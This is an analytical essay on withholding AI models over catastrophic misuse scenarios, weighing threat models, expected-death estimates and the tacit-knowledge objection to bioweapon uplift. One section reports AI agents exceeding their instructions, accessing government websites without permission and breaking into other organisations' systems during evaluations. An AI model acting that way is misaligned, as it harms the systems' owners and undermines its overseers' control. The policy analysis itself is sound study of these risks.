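# Withholding AI models because of catastrophic misuse scenarios, and the objection that the scenarios are implausible

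## What withholding a model means, and what a misuse scenario is

A company withholds an artificial intelligence (AI) model when it has finished training the model but keeps it for its own staff, delays the launch, or offers access only to customers it has picked. Some reasons for withholding are commercial. The contested reason is a misuse scenario, which is a description of how a malicious person could use the model to cause a catastrophe. These scenarios most often involve building a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. The company must decide whether such a scenario is reason enough to withhold the model.

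Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced such a decision in February 2025. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior members of its safety team worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone create bioweapons if released without the right safeguards, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, learned of this days before the planned launch. Competitors were rushing to release their own models. Developers did hold back other models, namely GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview. Whether such a warning justifies a delay depends partly on what the company could still fix after a launch, and partly on what kind of claim the warning is.

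### Release options and what a developer can undo

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access to a model. They range from no access for anyone outside the company to full release, where anyone may download, alter and share the model along with the code and data behind it. The critical component is the model's weights, the numerical parameters produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Four positions on this scale matter most when deciding whether to withhold a model.

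| Release option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Anything, including deleting the model, unless somebody steals the weights |
| Selected partners | People or organisations the developer has vetted | End a partner's access, change the safeguards, watch how partners use the model |
| Public access through the company's servers | Anyone with an account, through an app or a connection to other software | Update filters for every user at once, monitor use, close accounts, shut the service down |
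| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Publish a newer version, which users may ignore |

A developer can reverse its decision to release a model as long as the model runs only on machines the developer controls. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists updated filters, revoked access, monitoring and a complete shutdown as the tools that remain after release, and notes that none of them works once the weights are public. But even a developer that keeps the weights private cannot take back answers people have already received. Revoking access would come too late if a single answer were enough to cause a disaster, but if an attacker needed months of repeated help, the developer would have time to catch them through monitoring.

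Websites that host open-weight models can delete their copies. Bengio and colleagues think this hinders casual wrongdoers but is a weak barrier to determined people, who can find a copy elsewhere. Users can also retrain the model on new examples (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing harmful requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, say that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose. Licence terms that forbid misuse are hard to enforce. Copies also cross borders, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

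Open weights also have large benefits. Researchers can inspect the model, people with little money can build on it, and users can run it on their own computers without sending private data to anyone. But publishing weights is irreversible, while a company that keeps them private can publish them later. Özcan and colleagues therefore want openness to increase in tiers as evidence of safety comes in. Weights that are kept private could still be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

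### Three things that people call a scenario

The word "scenario" covers thought experiments, threat models and measured results, and arguments about withholding often slide from one to another.

A thought experiment involves assuming that a model has some ability and working out what would follow. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on advanced AI, says that if an AI system gained expert-level ability in virology, its public release could enable inexpert attackers to engineer catastrophic biological weapons. Amodei reasoned similarly in January 2026, in a passage that Gizmodo quoted, writing that if enough ill-disposed people have "an easy way to kill millions of people", one of them will eventually use it. Such a conditional can be sound even if no existing model meets its condition. It gives a developer a reason to look for a particular ability, but it can't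 show that a finished model has the ability or that the ability would be sufficient to cause the harm. The virology example assumes that a model's expert knowledge would enable inexpert people to produce a weapon, and most of the critics' objections are to this assumption.

A threat model specifies who acts, with what resources, by which steps, and at which of those steps the AI model helps. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides each danger into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Developers vary widely in how precisely they describe the attacker. Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve companies and found that one, Magic, had specified a talented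 computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other policies gave only a label such as "terrorists", and some described no attacker.

When a scenario is this specific, an opponent can point to a step and argue that this person, with this budget, would fail there. This detail does not make the scenario likely. Chin acknowledges that each pathway in the paper is one example among many possible ones, and assigns no probabilities.

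A measured result concerns an actual model under stated conditions. Developers and outside researchers mostly get one by asking the model a set of questions, having specialists play the attacker (red-teaming), or running trials in which only some participants have the model. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts on a test of troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. That is strong evidence about what o3 could answer, but much weaker evidence about what a beginner with those answers could do at a laboratory bench. Inferring the second from the first requires a threat model. Researchers mostly test harmless stand-in tasks, because a study of real weapons work could break national law or an international treaty.

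Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, for example, produced no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's danger level for weapons assistance, but the company could not rule it out, so it released the model with the stronger protections. This is precautionary classification, which means treating a model as having reached a danger level because nobody can show that it hasn't.

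The warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have rested on any of these three foundations, and the claim that a model "could be used to help create bioweapons" is not enough to tell which.

### Uplift, added risk, thresholds and safeguards

Four terms recur throughout the dispute, and a door lock can illustrate them. Suppose a company finishes a chatbot that gives good advice on opening locks without a key. An untrained person needs four hours to open an ordinary front door with the help of online videos, but only one hour with the chatbot. The three hours saved are the uplift, which means how much more a person achieves with the model than with the best alternative, in this case the videos. Comparing the chatbot with no help at all would exaggerate the uplift.

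Added risk, which much of the literature calls marginal risk, is the harm the release causes in the town beyond what the videos, crowbars and rival chatbots already cause. It can differ sharply from uplift. Even a huge improvement in lock-picking adds hardly any burglaries if the local burglars all break windows, while a small improvement might add quite a few if many people in the town are put off burglary only by the trouble of learning how.

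A capability threshold is a level of ability that the company decides in advance will trigger action. It might announce that if the model can help an untrained person open a high-security lock in an afternoon, the company will strengthen its protections or withhold the model. AI developers publish commitments in this if-then form. The protections are called safeguards. The company can train the chatbot to refuse, filter questions and answers, check that a customer is a locksmith, and watch for an account that asks about forty different doors in one night. All of these except the trained refusals run outside the model, on the company's servers, so a person who downloads the weights can use the model without them and train the refusals away.

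### The chain from intention to harm

To use a weapon that could kill many people, an attacker has to complete every step in a series. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) divides a biological attack into six steps, from forming a malicious intent to releasing a tested pathogen. A slightly more general sequence also fits other weapons.

| Step | What has to happen | Where a text answer can enter |
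| --- | --- | --- |
| Intention | Someone decides to cause mass harm | Hardly at all, since the person usually brings the motive |
| Planning | The person chooses a method and works out the stages | Directly, because a plan consists of information |
| Materials | The person gets hold of supplies and equipment | As advice, while money, access and legal controls remain obstacles |
| Production | The person makes the weapon and finds out whether it works | As explanation and troubleshooting, while the physical work remains |
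| Delivery | The weapon reaches its victims | As advice only |
| Effect | People come to harm, to a degree that depends on the public response | Not on the attacker's side |

The 2024 paper gives its six steps rough ratings, which it describes as notional. Forming an intention, making a plan and finding biological data take little time or money, and the attacker will probably manage them. Physical production and testing take a great deal of time, money, knowledge and equipment, and the attacker will probably fail. Release falls in between. If these ratings are roughly right, a model that helps only with planning makes an already easy step easier.

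How much advice raises the risk of an attack depends on which step it helps with. In an invented example, a person who already intends an attack has an 80% chance of arriving at a workable plan, a 1% chance of then getting the materials and producing the weapon, and a 50% chance of delivering it, which makes the overall chance 0.4%. Flawless planning advice would raise the 80% to 100% and the overall chance to 0.5%. Advice that raised the production step from 1% to 5% would raise the overall chance to 2%, five times the original figure. Much of the argument over biological misuse is about whether written advice can improve the odds at the production step, given that laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and struggle to write down.

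The paper also gives a formal way to isolate the AI's contribution. It treats risk as a set of triples, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence, and pairs every scenario with an otherwise identical one in which the attacker also uses AI. Risk goes up if either the probability or the consequence is higher in the AI version and the other term does not fall by more. For a single obstacle, one can imagine the same person trying once with a search engine and once with a search engine plus a chatbot. The chatbot has made a difference only if the two attempts end differently. According to the paper, it is reasonable to assume that chatbots increase the chance of finding the information an attacker needs, but by an unknown amount, so a risk manager cannot tell whether the increase matters. More recent measurements provide evidence about that amount, so the 2024 paper is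 now more useful for its framework than for its account of what AI can do.

The chain looks quite different for computer attacks, which, as Chin points out, can take place entirely in the digital domain and in theory without human involvement. Program code is text, so a model's answer may be the finished tool rather than advice on making one, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software) could also deliver it. An objection based on the need for laboratory skill has little force here.

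### Misuse by people, and models that exceed their instructions

The discussion so far assumes a human wrongdoer, but several of the best-known delays of 2026 had another cause. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without permission.

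Bengio and colleagues classify misuse and loss of control separately, as malicious use and malfunction. Chin distinguishes them by the source of the danger and whether the harm is intended. With biological weapons, the source is a human who intends the harm, while in a sudden loss of control it is the AI, with or without intent. The remedies also differ in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which ties preventing misuse to the safeguards that developers put in place and test, and preventing loss of control to careful training, the ability to look inside a model, and the willingness to hold it back when something looks wrong.

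Withholding a model from the public is also less effective against unauthorised behaviour, because it doesn't prevent break-ins that start in the developer's own tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026 in which models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems, all during evaluations.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 contained both kinds of decision. The company delayed training its next model by six weeks to work on security and on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. It also postponed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse had improved, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve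 safety* described the postponement more broadly, as a pause on the general release of new advanced models. Only the postponed release counts as withholding because of what users might do. The delays of 2026 that were about the models' own conduct are not evidence that developers believe in bioweapon scenarios or have overreacted to them.

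## The case for withholding a model because of what someone might do with it

The argument for withholding a model usually begins with an extreme case. If a model could tell anyone who asked how to kill millions of people with things they already owned, nobody should release it. Most critics of the AI companies would agree, but they doubt that any real model is like this. The extreme case predates chatbots, and its most careful version shows why people find it persuasive and how much it assumes.

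### Bostrom's easy nuclear weapons

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made one with just a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

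In Bostrom's telling, Szilard sees the danger at once and has no good way to contain it. He can persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which spreads the secret. The American government might ban nuclear physics, but some of the students it shut out would work out the secret, and so would scientists abroad. After the first cities were destroyed, governments would start confiscating glass and batteries, too late to save many other places. Even in the ending Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under constant surveillance.

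The misuse scenario assumes a large population, not an attacker with unusual gifts. Bostrom uses "apocalyptic residual" for people who would cause mass destruction even at high cost to themselves, and he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence. In a world of eight billion, that would be at least 8,000 people. None of them could destroy civilisation alone, but a few hundred could each destroy a city. Bostrom guesses that halving the residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many attackers a new technology would require.

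A weapon that is hard to make can still threaten civilisation if a single use kills enough people. Bostrom argues that civilisation would be in danger if anyone could build a hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, but that most cities would probably escape destruction if it took five semi-skilled people a year to make one bulky, low-yield bomb. If those five people could instead spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. So a developer can't rule out catastrophe just by showing that an attack would remain fairly difficult even with its model. It also has to consider how many people a successful attack would kill.

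Two of Bostrom's qualifications matter for AI. He regards it as an open question whether any such technology remains to be discovered, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does. He also thinks censorship is a stopgap at best, because "we can invent but we cannot un-invent" and other people will rediscover whatever one person hides. The general remedies he considers are intensive surveillance and much stronger global governance. He still sees a use for withholding a technology, because delay lets protective technologies arrive before the destructive ones they guard against.

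### Amodei on motive and ability

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that people rarely have both the motive and the ability to commit mass killing. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character, a promising career and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" may want to kill many people but can't do it. A sufficiently capable model would give a virologist's ability to the loner, who lacks the virologist's reasons for restraint.

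Highly skilled people sometimes turn to violence. Amodei's examples include Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But such attackers are rare, and none of those he lists used a contagious agent, which he attributes to a lack of ability. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as models make one widely possible, but he worries that a small chance per person adds up over millions of people and several years.

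Amodei describes a model that walks an average person through a long process, probably over weeks or months, and sorts out problems as they arise, much as technical support does for a broken computer. This is his answer to people who say that the facts are already online, because a search engine doesn't troubleshoot. But help that takes weeks also leaves time for monitoring, so his scenario is a stronger argument against publishing a model's weights than against selling access to it.

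The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that even if a model made an attack possible, the people it helped most might not attempt one. A biological weapon may well infect its maker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent men. The months of careful work may also demand more patience than a disturbed person has. Amodei accepts all this but calls it "very flimsy protection". Motives change, ideological terrorists can be very patient (he cites the hijackers of 11 September 2001), and even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". His reply shows that reluctance doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't indicate how many people would try, and any estimate of the danger depends on that number.

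Amodei wants developers to add safeguards to such models, and does not conclude that they should withhold them. He says that Anthropic runs a separate filter for weapons-related answers, which in some models accounts for close to 5% of the cost of serving users. He also wants better defences against disease, and wants governments to require transparency from developers. An argument for withholding a model also needs a reason to think that measures like these won't be enough.

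### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the case for withholding a particular model has six premises.

1. Some capabilities are so dangerous that a developer should not release a model that has them.
2. This model has such a capability, or there is a serious chance that it does.
3. Some of the people who got access would try to use it to cause a catastrophe, and they would have a real chance of success.
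4. Safeguards on a released model would not reduce the danger enough.
5. Withholding the model would keep the capability from at least some of those people.
6. The harm this prevents is greater than the benefit that everyone else loses.

The story of the easy bomb supports only the opening premise, that some capability would justify withholding. Bostrom stipulates the rest: the method works for anyone, every house has the materials, no safeguard exists, and the discovery has no benefits that could offset the loss of the cities. A developer with a finished model instead has to find out what the model can do, who would misuse it, and what obstacles they would face. Whether withholding the model keeps anything from anyone also depends on which rival models and sources of information are already available.

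Most disputes are about the claim that this model may have the capability. "May" can describe two different situations. A company might have run good tests on which the model scored close to the danger level, which is a reason to raise one's estimate of the risk. Or its tests might be too crude to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, in which case failing to rule out the danger reflects the limits of the tests more than the model's abilities. Anthropic's precautionary classification of Claude Opus 4 is easier to defend if its tests were good and the model scored close to the danger level.

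Amodei says that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed models possibly doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to making a weapon. By January 2026 he believed that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science degree in a field other than biology through the whole process. These are a developer's judgements about its own products, and independent trials would be better evidence.

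The evidence looked much thinner in December 2024, when *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack beyond what internet access already posed. Models have improved so much since then that this conclusion no longer settles the question for current ones. But the paper also criticized the lack of detailed work on how better access to information would lead, through all the later steps of an attack, to actual harm. That criticism was correct, and some of the numerical estimates published in 2025 are attempts to fill the gap.

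### Acting before there is proof

People who favour withholding don't think a developer should wait for conclusive evidence that a model can help a beginner kill thousands of people, because that evidence could only come from a successful attack or an experiment that nobody could lawfully run. Amodei adds that in biology the attacker has the advantage. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while governments have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they respond extremely quickly, much of the damage will already be done.

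A developer can also reverse a mistaken decision to withhold a model more easily than a mistaken decision to release one. If a company withholds a harmless model for six months, it loses six months of sales and its users lose six months of benefits, but it can still release the model afterward. It can't recall a dangerous model's weights once it has published them, or undo the deaths if someone uses the model in an attack.

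Delaying a release is valuable because of what the developer can learn or build in the meantime. Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance that its new open-weight model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would lead to 100,000 deaths. The expected death toll from releasing it now is 2,000 (2% of 100,000). If a test that will show whether the model is dangerous is six months away, the company should wait unless the model would save more than 2,000 lives in those months, even though it is very probably harmless. But if no such test is coming, the company will know no more in six months than it does today.

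The harm from delay can't always be undone either. If a model would speed up medical research, some patients will die before the treatments reach them. The difference between wrongly releasing a model and wrongly withholding it is also much smaller when the company keeps the weights, because it can still withdraw access.

### Expected deaths

People who accept these claims worry about even small amounts of help, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five groups a year attempt a biological attack, that each has a 0.1% chance of success, and that a success kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 5 × 0.001 × 10,000,000, or 50,000 deaths a year. A model that doubled the chance of success would add another 50,000. A model that raised the chance by a twentieth, from 0.1% to 0.105%, would add 2,500.

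These figures are averages, and the deaths would be spread very unevenly over time. With the numbers above, a successful attack happens about once in 200 years, so nearly every year has no deaths. The chance of going 25 years without a successful attack is about 88%, and it would still be about 78% if a model doubled the success rate. Twenty-five years without one would therefore tell us very little about whether the model had doubled the rate, so people have to estimate the inputs by other means.

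The most detailed attempt comes from GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers only attackers who try to start an epidemic, alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. Righetti multiplies six factors.

| Factor | What has to be estimated |
| --- | --- |
| Actors | How many people have enough money, grouped by their scientific training |
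| Laboratory success | What share of them could make a known virus in a working laboratory |
| Operational success | What share could also get past the practical and legal obstacles outside it |
| Radicalisation | What share would try to do so in a given year |
| Escalation | How likely a release is to kill at least 10,000 people |
| Damage | How many people such an epidemic would kill |

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people in the world could currently make a known virus, that very few of them would ever want to, that a release would have about a one in five chance of causing an epidemic, and that the epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. The result is a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year and about 2,000 expected deaths a year. This is lower than the 3,750 deaths you get by multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million because Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each with different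 values for the uncertain factors, and reported the middle result.

Righetti then imagines AI systems that pass two tests. In one, a randomised trial finds that they raise the share of science graduates who can make a moderately difficult virus from 1% to 11%. In the other, they help such graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. He estimates that, without countermeasures by developers and governments, the number of capable people would grow to about 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 1%, and expected deaths to 14,000 a year. Using an American government figure of roughly $8.75 million per life, he values the additional 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, the sum OpenAI's safety policy uses to define severe harm. If AI also helped attackers discover new viruses, expected deaths might reach 50,000 a year.

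Righetti's estimates of who would try run against Amodei's picture. Amodei thinks trained biologists are the least likely to want a massacre. Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt this particular crime, and thirty times as likely as people with less training, partly because they are more aware of the option and have better odds of succeeding. Both could be right, since wanting to kill is different from choosing this way of doing it. Under Righetti's assumptions, AI multiplies the number of capable people by eleven but the risk by only seven, because he thinks most of the newly capable people are unlikely to try, even after he doubles the rate at which they would try to allow for AI.

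How long people persist also limits the effect of AI. Righetti estimates from past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters that only about 8% of people who put a month into such a project would keep going for a year. Helping that minority a little would not change the total much. To change it much, a model would have to enable people who now give up after three to six months to succeed, which would take a great deal of help.

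### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Its paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. An increase of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of at least 100,000 deaths adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

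The same experts thought countermeasures would remove most of the increase. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against tricks that get around refusals and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The measures on the AI side included a requirement to keep the weights of the most advanced models private, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The survey therefore supports closed weights and good safeguards much more than it supports refusing to sell access at all.

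| Whose estimate | Event | Chance per year at present | Chance per year with more capable AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Righetti | Lone attackers cause an epidemic with over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's eleven reviewers (median) | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (median) | Humans cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |

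The rows are only partly independent, so they confirm each other less than they seem to. Righetti took several of his inputs from the Institute's survey, and the Institute helped him gather his reviewers' views. The events also differ, since the survey covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and included states and organised groups as well as loners. Figures for Righetti's study also differ between GovAI's web abstract and the full text. The abstract gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 expected deaths and $120 billion, while the full text gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, 12,000 expected deaths and $100 billion. None of these gaps is large compared with the uncertainty, but they are a reason not to rely on any one number.

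A writer on AI safety gave a much higher estimate in 2025 for open weights alone, though he declines to campaign against publishing them. He is very uncertain, but expects about 100,000 more deaths a year if companies release the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons than if such models exist only behind good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from an increase of somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people.

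On those figures alone, he thinks publishing the weights would do more harm than good. But he puts the chance that AI systems eventually escape human control and take over at roughly 30%. He believes open weights reduce this larger danger, because outside researchers can study and alter the models and the public becomes more aware of what AI can do. He concludes that the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, though he is too unsure to argue for release. He expects to change his mind once models can substantially speed up AI research or the development of new weapons.

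His reasoning depends on researchers using the large open models that pose the danger. Some of his readers replied that most researchers work with small ones. If so, developers could withhold the large models and lose little of the benefit. His case shows that a person can accept a very high estimate of the deaths and still reject the case for withholding, because of a release's other effects.

### Guesses as inputs

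All of these results rest on judgements that nobody can check directly. Righetti estimates that between 0.03 and 3 in every million trained biologists would attempt an attack each year, a hundredfold range. His estimate of a one in five chance that a release would become an epidemic relies heavily on private conversations with experts, who disagreed. A critic can fairly object that multiplying six guesses is not a reliable way to estimate the death toll. When Righetti carries the uncertainty through the calculation, the expected toll with more capable AI could be anywhere from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year.

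The forecasters' record gives this objection some support. Most respondents to the Institute's survey thought that AI would not match top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them within months. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey in which the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with access to AI models to complete three laboratory tasks in a trial. About 5% did. So forecasters had underestimated how well models could answer questions, but overestimated how much the answers would help a beginner. Virologists overestimated the novices' success by more than the superforecasters did.

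The later survey also casts doubt on the jump from 0.3% to 1.5%. By then, o3 had already passed the test on which that jump depended, yet the 77 forecasters in the new group again put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. Those who answered a second time, after hearing the results of the trial, lowered it to 0.2%. They were mostly different people from the earlier group, they answered a slightly different question, and they may have assumed that companies would add safeguards. Still, the fivefold increase that experts predicted is weak support for withholding a model, because it did not appear in forecasts made after the test was passed.

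Defenders of the estimates reply that a developer has to decide anyway, and that a company that releases a model because the numbers are uncertain is also acting on a guess about the risk, without writing it down. Setting out the factors lets a critic say which one is wrong and see how much it matters. Righetti published an online version of his calculation so that readers could put in their own values. Parry and colleagues found that the middle half of forecasters' estimates initially ranged from 0.005% to 1%, but that the estimates moved closer together once the forecasters had seen the trial and one another's answers, which suggests that evidence can narrow the disagreement.

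Analysts have used the same method for other rare disasters. Righetti's examples are bombs on passenger aircraft, nuclear terrorism, and research that makes pathogens more dangerous. These precedents show that the method is an accepted way to think about attacks with little or no history, but not that its answers are reliable. Righetti acknowledges that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions from similar models. He draws on this literature to recommend keeping the calculation simple, explaining each judgement in words, and reporting the range of expert opinion along with the middle value. A number produced this way can help a developer see that one danger deserves more attention than another, but it isn't reliable enough to support a rule that would, say, permit a release at 9,000 expected deaths and forbid it at 11,000.

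### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Another objection is that a large enough harm will dominate any such calculation, however unlikely it is. A one in a million chance per year of killing all eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year, not far from the 12,000 that Righetti attributes to AI in his main scenario. Nobody can tell a one in a million chance from one in a hundred million by looking at the evidence, but choosing the second lowers the estimate from 8,000 deaths a year to 80. Someone free to imagine ever worse outcomes could justify withholding almost anything. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets your wallet by promising an astronomically large reward that you can't quite rule out.

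Very large events strongly influence the published figures. Righetti compared several ways of estimating how many people an epidemic kills, and most gave averages between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the expected harm may therefore come from epidemics so large that they have almost no precedent.

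But the argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities if the central estimates are anywhere near right. A 1% chance per year is a chance of nearly 10% over a decade, and people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. Removing the most extreme epidemics would cut Righetti's total by a factor of perhaps three or four, but would still leave thousands of expected deaths a year. The objection is stronger against someone who accepts the low end of his range, a present risk of 0.02% a year, and relies on the size of the catastrophe to make up the difference, and it is strongest against a warning that gives no probability.

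### Where the argument stops

The calculation also gives no point at which the risk is small enough to accept. In the invented example, a model that improved an attacker's chances by 5% added 2,500 deaths a year, and an improvement of 0.2% would still add 100. A good chemistry textbook, a search engine or a university course might help an attacker that much. Each new model is a little more useful than the last, to attackers as well as everyone else, so a developer that withheld anything with a positive expected death toll would never release a model again.

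One reply, sound in principle, is that the benefits should be counted too. If a model adds 2,500 expected deaths a year through misuse but saves 5,000 people through better medicine, and no safeguard can prevent the misuse while keeping the medical benefit, the argument favours releasing it. But neither of the best-known estimates, Righetti's calculation and the Institute's survey, includes an estimate of the benefits of release. The writer who did weigh the benefits of open weights hesitantly favoured release.

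Amodei considers voluntary measures by companies an easy choice. He is more cautious about laws, because they can destroy economic value and impose rules on people who think the danger is imaginary and have "some chance" of being right. He would begin with rules that make developers disclose what they find, and he says much stronger action should wait for better evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed in January 2026. With these limits, his argument does not justify every proposed restriction, but each company still decides how much evidence is enough for its own models.

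Bostrom's point about timing suggests a limit on how long a model should be withheld. If others will eventually build an equally capable model, a delay helps only if someone uses it to put protection in place, such as a better filter, a law on screening orders of genetic material, or a faster way to make vaccines. A developer that withholds a model on these grounds should be able to name the protection it is waiting for and say roughly when it will be ready.

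## The objection that written instructions are not what stops an attacker

The case for withholding a model assumes that some people who misused it would have a real chance of success. Many specialists in biological weapons doubt this. Scientists published step-by-step instructions, called protocols, for most of the relevant techniques long before chatbots existed, and hardly anyone has turned them into a weapon. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, that "finding instructions isn't the hard part". If so, a model that finds them faster does not remove the main obstacle.

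Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) accept in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that chatbots may give non-experts easier access to sensitive knowledge, and that suppliers sell much of the equipment and material for ordinary medical and commercial work. But they argue that if knowledge and supplies were enough, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded in making biological weapons. Living organisms evolve and react to how people handle them, so anyone who works with them has to learn by trial and error. Lentzos and colleagues consider the skill gained this way a greater barrier than getting the materials.

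The objection would fail if models also helped with the later steps, and most of the argument is now about whether they do.

### What a protocol leaves out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a skilled person can use but can't fully explain. Most people who ride a bicycle couldn't write instructions that would keep a beginner upright. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author, traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used it to explain how buyers and sellers act on local understanding, and to Michael Polanyi, who argued that scientists depend on inherited practical knowledge as well as explicit methods.

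Olvera's simplest example is the pipette, a precise dropper that every biology student learns to use. A protocol may tell the reader to "pipette gently", but how gently depends on the liquid, the volume, the instrument and how long the sample has been standing. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right. Experienced workers also know that their own incubator runs warm on hot days, or notice the faint smell of a contaminated culture before it looks wrong under the microscope. Someone working alone in a garage would see cultures die and might not find out why for weeks.

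The best-known defender of the objection is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she describes a case from laser research. Scientists measured the quality of sapphire by hanging it from a greased thread. During the Cold War, Soviet laboratories reported results so good that Western scientists suspected they were made up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a visiting Soviet scientist showed a British laboratory how he did it. The British scientists had greased the thread with animal fat, while he ran it behind his ear or under his nose to coat it with oil from his skin.

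The trick can be described in one sentence, so the British scientists could have learned it from a model able to produce that sentence. But even after watching the visitor get his results, they needed about a year of practice to match them, partly because some people's skin is too dry and other people's is too oily. Words could therefore have conveyed only part of the knowledge they were missing.

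Even someone who has learned a technique may also be unable to repeat it elsewhere. A Belgian researcher spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning to prepare an extract from cells, and eventually succeeded, but he couldn't do it back in Belgium. His colleagues suspected the water, though they never confirmed it. The New York laboratory had learned to buy one ingredient from the same supplier in the same season, and its preparations still sometimes failed. A protocol written in one place therefore needs adapting to another, and the person adapting it has to notice which differences matter.

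Some people who do this work think the difficulty is overstated. A reader of Olvera's essay, who reports having worked with DNA, replied that basic hand-eye coordination is enough for most liquids, and that first-year chemistry courses already teach students to spot the measurement errors she describes. The comment is anonymous and deserves limited weight, but it points to a real gap in the argument. Examples of delicate procedures show that some laboratory work demands rare skill, but not how much of the work an attacker would need to do is like that.

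### Materials, testing, delivery and secrecy

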